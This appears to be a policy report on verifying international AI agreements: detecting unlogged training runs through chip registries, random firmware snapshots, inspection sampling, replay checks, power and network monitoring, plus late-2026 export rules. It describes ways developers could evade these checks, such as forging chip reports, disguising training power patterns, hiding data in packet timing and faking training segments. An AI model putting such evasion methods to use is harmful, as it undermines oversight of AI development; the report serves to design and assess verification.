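A government can also order a cloud company to help it and keep quiet. The company controls the hypervisor, the network and the firmware supply, so it could try to record data entering or leaving the protected area. The clinic's encryption should protect the notes on the way in, but not if the company is forced to supply altered firmware that the clinic's checks accept.

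The ethresear.ch post gives national security letters as its example. These are US demands for records that usually forbid the recipient to disclose the demand, and the post reports more than 11,000 of them in 2023. It overstates their power by suggesting that such a letter would probably get the government everything. The letters cover only certain types of records, such as subscriber details, so the government would need another legal power to obtain the notes or demand altered firmware.

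The author also suggests that a government could compel Intel or AMD to hand over the keys of individual machines, but admits that this is speculative. This would require the chip makers to have kept those keys. Intel keeps the platform keys of some multi-processor servers, but that doesn't establish that it has a copy of every processor's secret. A government that controlled both the cloud company and the keys could forge the attestation and intercept the data.

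Dionna Glaze, an engineer who worked on firmware transparency at Google before moving to Apple, sees this threat as a reason to use confidential computing. In a statement the post quotes, she describes its purpose as "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive". She also argues that a cloud company wouldn't order staff to steal from customers, because one whistleblower could destroy the business. That argument is convincing about theft for profit, but weaker when the law compels the company to act and forbids employees to talk about it.

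Using operators in several countries helps only with some problems. If three of them run the same reproducible evaluation, one honest operator is enough to reveal a false score. But each extra copy of the weights or the clinic's notes can leak, as it can in an audit on several makers' TEEs. Here, the leak could come from an order forcing any one operator to hand over its copy. Cryptographic methods can split data so that no single operator sees all of it, but they slow the computation and require much more network traffic.

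## Detecting models and training runs that were never recorded

Suppose two countries agree not to train models above a certain size without outside safety tests. A developer in one of them logs twelve training runs, and all twelve pass every check. If the developer also trained a thirteenth model without logging it, the proofs for the other twelve would be exactly the same. Inclusion proofs show only that particular entries exist. The completeness problem is that no proof from the log can show that the developer recorded every run.

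Under Certificate Transparency, browsers reject certificates that aren't in a log, and the clinic's program rejects unlogged software in the same way. Both rules work because the certificate or software can't be used until it passes a check. A secretly trained model never has to pass one, because its developer can use it in-house. The treaty partner cares more about an unlogged thirteenth run than about the twelve in the log.

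*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses security hardware that would report on an AI chip's work. Inspectors could match every publicly available model to a training run that this hardware had verified. If they all match, no public model came from a hidden run. The paper also infers that a large hidden run is then unlikely, but this inference is much weaker because a developer can keep the resulting model private.

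### Accounting for every chip's time

Large training runs occupy many specialised chips for weeks. If every such chip is in a registry and its owner must account for how the chip's time is used, a verifier can look for unaccounted chip time instead of searching for the unrecorded model itself.

If a registry lists 10,000 accelerators for one owner, they can supply 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the logged jobs account for 6.6 million, the remaining 600,000 are enough to run 833 chips for the whole month. The owner may have a good explanation, such as repairs or a shortage of customers, but must provide it and support it with evidence. An owner can also hide unexplained hours by claiming that a declared job took longer than it did, so the verifier has to check how much work each declared job needed.

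In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit proposes starting the registry at the factories. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make sufficiently advanced chips. An international body could count the chips as they leave these plants and record every change of owner. Hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use in 2023, and governments may be unable to find many of them.

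Governments are a long way from having such a registry. Malaysia is a major data centre location, and its trade minister told Parliament on 1 December 2026 that "we do not even know who is importing these chips", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests looking for unregistered chips by examining suppliers' documents, infrared satellite images and news reports, then inspecting suspicious sites. Inspectors could also compare data centres with their building plans to look for hidden rooms.

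### Shavit's proposal

For registered chips, Shavit's scheme works roughly as follows:

1. At random moments, about once every ten days in his calculations, firmware on each chip pauses the work and hashes the part of the model's weights in the chip's memory. The chip stores this digest, or signs it and sends it to a server the verifier trusts.
2. For every run, the developer keeps a training transcript containing the settings, the data in order of use, and copies of the weights saved along the way, called checkpoints.
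3. Inspectors pick chips at random from the registry. They check each chip's serial number, read its digests and look for signs of tampering.
4. For each digest, the developer has to name a matching transcript, at first by giving only the transcript's own digest.
5. The developer and the verifier test the transcript on computers that both trust and that have no outside connection, so the data and weights stay secret.
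6. The same computers check whether the run broke a rule, for instance by using too much computing power.

The snapshots have to happen at random times because a developer who knew the schedule could put fake weights into memory just before each one. A snapshot's digest identifies the run because a different run is extremely unlikely to produce the same millions of numbers. If the developer has no transcript for a digest, the inspectors have found an undeclared run.

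Shavit assumes that an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its protections. He relies on inspectors to notice the damage, which he considers nearly impossible to hide after most attacks. The attacks of 2025 weaken the assumption that inspectors will notice, because an owner can copy a server's key and then remove the equipment used to copy it.

The chips used for AI training also run other heavy computations, such as climate models, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for firmware to distinguish the two. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt from the scheme, and its guarantee would not cover them.

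### How many chips to inspect

If 1% of an owner's chips took part in a forbidden run, each random check has a 99% chance of missing it. With 300 independent checks, the chance of finding at least one of those chips is:

```
1 − 0.99^300  =  1 − 0.049  ≈  95%
```

This holds whether the owner has 10,000 chips or a million, as long as the share is 1%. But a run of a given size takes up a smaller share of a larger fleet. In one of Shavit's examples, a run of about 10^25 operations occupies 314 NVIDIA H100s for a year. For an owner with 100,000 chips, 771 inspections over the year give a 90% chance of catching it. For an owner with 10 million, the number rises to about 77,000.

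Small runs are much harder to catch. To find one the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, inspectors would have to make about 24,300 checks a year on the fleet of 100,000.

The basic formula assumes that the registry is complete, that inspectors choose freely, and that every check of a guilty chip reveals the violation. Suppose 10,000 chips stand in 100 racks of 100, and the forbidden run used all the chips in one rack:

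| What changes | Chance that 300 checks find the run |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% |
| Half of the guilty chips are missing from the registry | 78% |
| Inspectors may visit only three racks, chosen at random, and check every chip there | 3% |
| False records pass inspection on nine out of ten guilty chips | 26% |
| The whole guilty rack is missing from the registry | 0% |

A more general formula covers missing chips and false records:

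```
chance = 1 − (1 − q × d)^n

q = share of registered chips that took part
d = chance that checking such a chip reveals the violation
n = number of independent checks
```

If false records pass nine times out of ten, d is 0.1, and inspectors need about 3,000 checks to get back to 95%. If the records always pass, or the chips aren't in the registry, extra checks don't help. Visiting three racks works so poorly because chips in the same rack usually do the same job, so inspectors learn little more from 100 checks in one rack than from a single check.

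The checks must also have a low rate of false alarms. If 1% of checks on innocent chips wrongly suggest a violation, 300 checks at an honest data centre will produce about three false alarms.

### Checking a declared run without trusting the chip

If the owner can forge a chip's reports, the verifier needs other evidence. The main methods differ in whether they can expose a run that nobody declared:

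| Method | What it can support | Can it expose an undeclared run? |
|---|---|---|
| Re-running parts of the training | The declared data and settings led to the declared weights | No |
| Cryptographic proof | A stated computation gave a stated result | No |
| Hashing network traffic | Data entering and leaving matches the declared work | Only if its results leave over the network |
| Measuring power | The chips are doing the declared kind of work | Yes, if the declared work doesn't include similar training |

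Repeating a whole run would cost as much as the original. Proof-of-learning, a method from 2021, repeats only selected segments. The verifier starts from one saved checkpoint, trains for k steps on the recorded data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint:

```
start from W(i), train for k steps, get W′
accept if the distance between W′ and W(i+k) is less than ε
```

The tolerance ε allows for rounding differences between machines. If a transcript has 1,000 equal segments, checking 20 of them takes 2% of the original computation. If the developer has faked a tenth of the segments, and each fake fails when checked, 20 random checks have about an 88% chance of finding at least one.

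Shavit cites later papers showing that forgeries can pass the original check. The method was also meant for a different dispute, in which a thief with a copy of a finished model claims to have trained it. A developer hiding a forbidden run knows the model's real history and may be willing to use more computing power on a forgery than on the run itself. Shavit calls this harder problem "proof-of-training-transcript" and leaves it open.

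He does suggest defences against simple tricks. A developer could report one long run as several short ones, each supposedly starting from random weights, so the rules can require starting weights that anyone can regenerate from a short random seed. The developer can also commit to the data and settings before training, when nobody knows what the snapshots will contain. Committing in advance doesn't work well for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, because much of the data doesn't exist until training is under way.

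Researchers have since made progress on exact replay, including the method that reproduced GPT-2's training across different GPUs. This would let the verifier set ε to zero, leaving a forger no room to deviate within a checked segment. Exact replay still wouldn't expose a fake segment that the verifier never checks.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) also discusses having several companies repeat the computation, with a referee to settle disagreements. Every company would need a copy of the secret data, as with evaluations run in several countries.

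A cryptographic proof, such as the zero-knowledge proofs that Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest for secret datasets, would avoid both the copying and the trust in hardware, but it takes a long time to compute. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports hundreds of seconds per request for models with billions of parameters, a figure that covers only answering requests, not training.

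Proving a training run takes far more work. A run on a trillion tokens processes as much text as a billion requests of 1,000 tokens each. At 300 seconds per request, proving those requests one after another would take about 9,500 years, not counting the extra computation that adjusts the weights. Many machines could share the work, but they would cost money.

Anchuri and colleagues propose a way to check inference that takes less computation than a full proof. The provider commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation in a Merkle tree, then reveals a few along random paths from the answer back to the request. This check is statistical, so it is less certain than a full proof.

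### Instruments outside the chip

Shavit's design puts the recorder inside the chip, but much of the work from 2025 and 2026 places it outside, where the owner has less control over it.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a device that hashes everything entering or leaving a data centre and sends the verifier only the digests. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of what the device sends, so the operator can confirm that it contains nothing else. The operator keeps the original data. Later the verifier picks digests at random, and the operator has to produce the matching data for checks in a secure facility. These checks can include repeating the computation. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, regardless of the amount of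 traffic.

An operator might hide messages in the timing of data packets or in little-used parts of their headers. The device therefore changes the timing and overwrites those parts with random numbers that both sides help to generate. Small variations in a model's answers could also carry hidden data if replay isn't exact.

Someone could train a secret model inside the building, but the design makes the results hard to send out. Guards are still needed to stop people from carrying the results out on a disk. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

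Power use can reveal training. In each training step, which takes about a second, the chips compute at high power and then exchange results at lower power. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates a data centre that trains a model while claiming to answer users' requests. The paper's method tracks this rhythm as its speed varies. With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, it detected at least 96% of undisguised runs at a 1% false-alarm rate.

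They also tried eight disguises, and only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the method. This hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, though over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of the runs. In small-scale training, the disguise also required 93–267% more computing power to reach the same result. These results are encouraging, but the power data was all simulated, and the method also flagged other computing jobs with a similar rhythm.

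Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of current from real GPUs with a coil that senses it from outside. A statistical model fitted only to idle time and inference flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. But if the operator secretly trains during the recording used to fit the model, the monitor treats training as normal and can miss it later.

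Power readings are less useful when the owner openly trains models. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out that a meter can't confirm that the declared work took place. An operator could declare one training run and carry out another that uses about as much power. The verifier would have to use the meter to limit the amount of unexplained work, and replay to test the operator's account of the rest.

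Other large computing jobs in the same building would also make the readings harder to interpret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore recommends separate data centres for AI. It also recommends keeping these centres away from sensitive military sites, where inspections could expose other secrets.

### Privacy, control and cost

The main argument for these systems is that rivals could check each other without handing over weights or data. They would exchange digests and run sensitive tests on isolated computers. Without such a method, each side has to take the other's word or assume it is cheating.

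Even so, a registry of chips with a record of how their time is used reveals who is computing and how much. Shavit would limit monitoring to data-centre chips because he considers policing people's own computers unacceptable. He accepts that small training runs, including some dangerous ones, would then escape monitoring. Data centres also have confidentiality agreements with their customers. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) says that companies renting out only space and power may not know who ultimately uses the chips.

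Chip makers would also gain a good deal of power. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service for data-centre GPUs, checks chips with NVIDIA's own root certificates and online verification service, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила платформу Fleet Intelligence для мониторинга парка ИИ-ускорителей*. A government that relied on it would depend on the company whose exports it was policing. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, notes that the software cannot switch chips off and that customers can inspect its code. This answers the worry about remote sabotage, but NVIDIA still decides which chips count as genuine.

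Verification interrupts training and requires computers for replay and storage for checkpoints, which can take up terabytes each. Shavit expects developers to accept an overhead of 1% far more readily than one of 20%. He also estimates that finding any run of about 10^25 operations would take around 232 inspectors worldwide, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. He assumes 10 million chips, a complete registry and 1,000 inspections per inspector each year.

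The case for monitoring is fairly strong for a small number of very large data centres, where a hidden run could do the most harm and inspections are affordable. It is much weaker for smaller owners, because their runs are far smaller and inspectors would need far more checks to find them.

### Law and proposals in late 2026

Most government action so far concerns where chips are and who uses them. A new US rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026), the export-control agency, says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries.

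National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chip suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that gives a company based in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at roughly 330 of NVIDIA's more advanced chips. BIS expects suppliers to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers. These records can show who rented the chips, but not what anyone trained on them.

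The rule's legal basis is open to question. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to say its export rules did not cover computing services, and that it had asked Congress to extend its authority.

The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. It was still a bill in early December. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which had yet to pass.

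The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists on-site audits, certification by a US-based company, and "ping" checks as acceptable methods. In a ping check, a chip exchanges signals with a trusted server at a known location. Because signals can't travel faster than light, the reply time sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. A House committee approved a later version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), that version does not require companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown.

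In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random. The sampling arithmetic supports this objection, because an owner who knows the audit date can remove incriminating equipment beforehand.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the chip-tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said in an interview that NVIDIA's representatives had told him they could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA did not confirm his account.

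On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that "neoclouds" outside the US, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, must install its tracking service, Fleet Intelligence. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the service already covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that NVIDIA also plans physical checks. The requirement is company policy, and NVIDIA announced no penalties for refusing. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that the cryptographic check works only on the two newest chip generations, and that a chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it.

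Malaysia plans to make data centres declare their electricity use and how many GPUs under US export controls they import. The government expects to present a data-centre bill in 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* warns that electricity figures can't give a reliable count of chips. An H100 is rated at 700 watts and a B200 at 1,000, but both may draw less in use, and the rest of the building uses power too, so inspectors would have to count the chips in person.

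People who work with the chips may be the best source of information about unregistered equipment. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes a bill that would give whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines that result from their reports. The Senate had passed the bill, but it still needed House approval.

Training records get less attention in these measures. The US rule and the Chip Security Act deal with customers and locations, and neither would create anything like Shavit's transcripts. The EU's AI Act requires most developers of general-purpose models to document how they trained the models they put on the EU market, including how much computing power they used. The developers write this documentation themselves.
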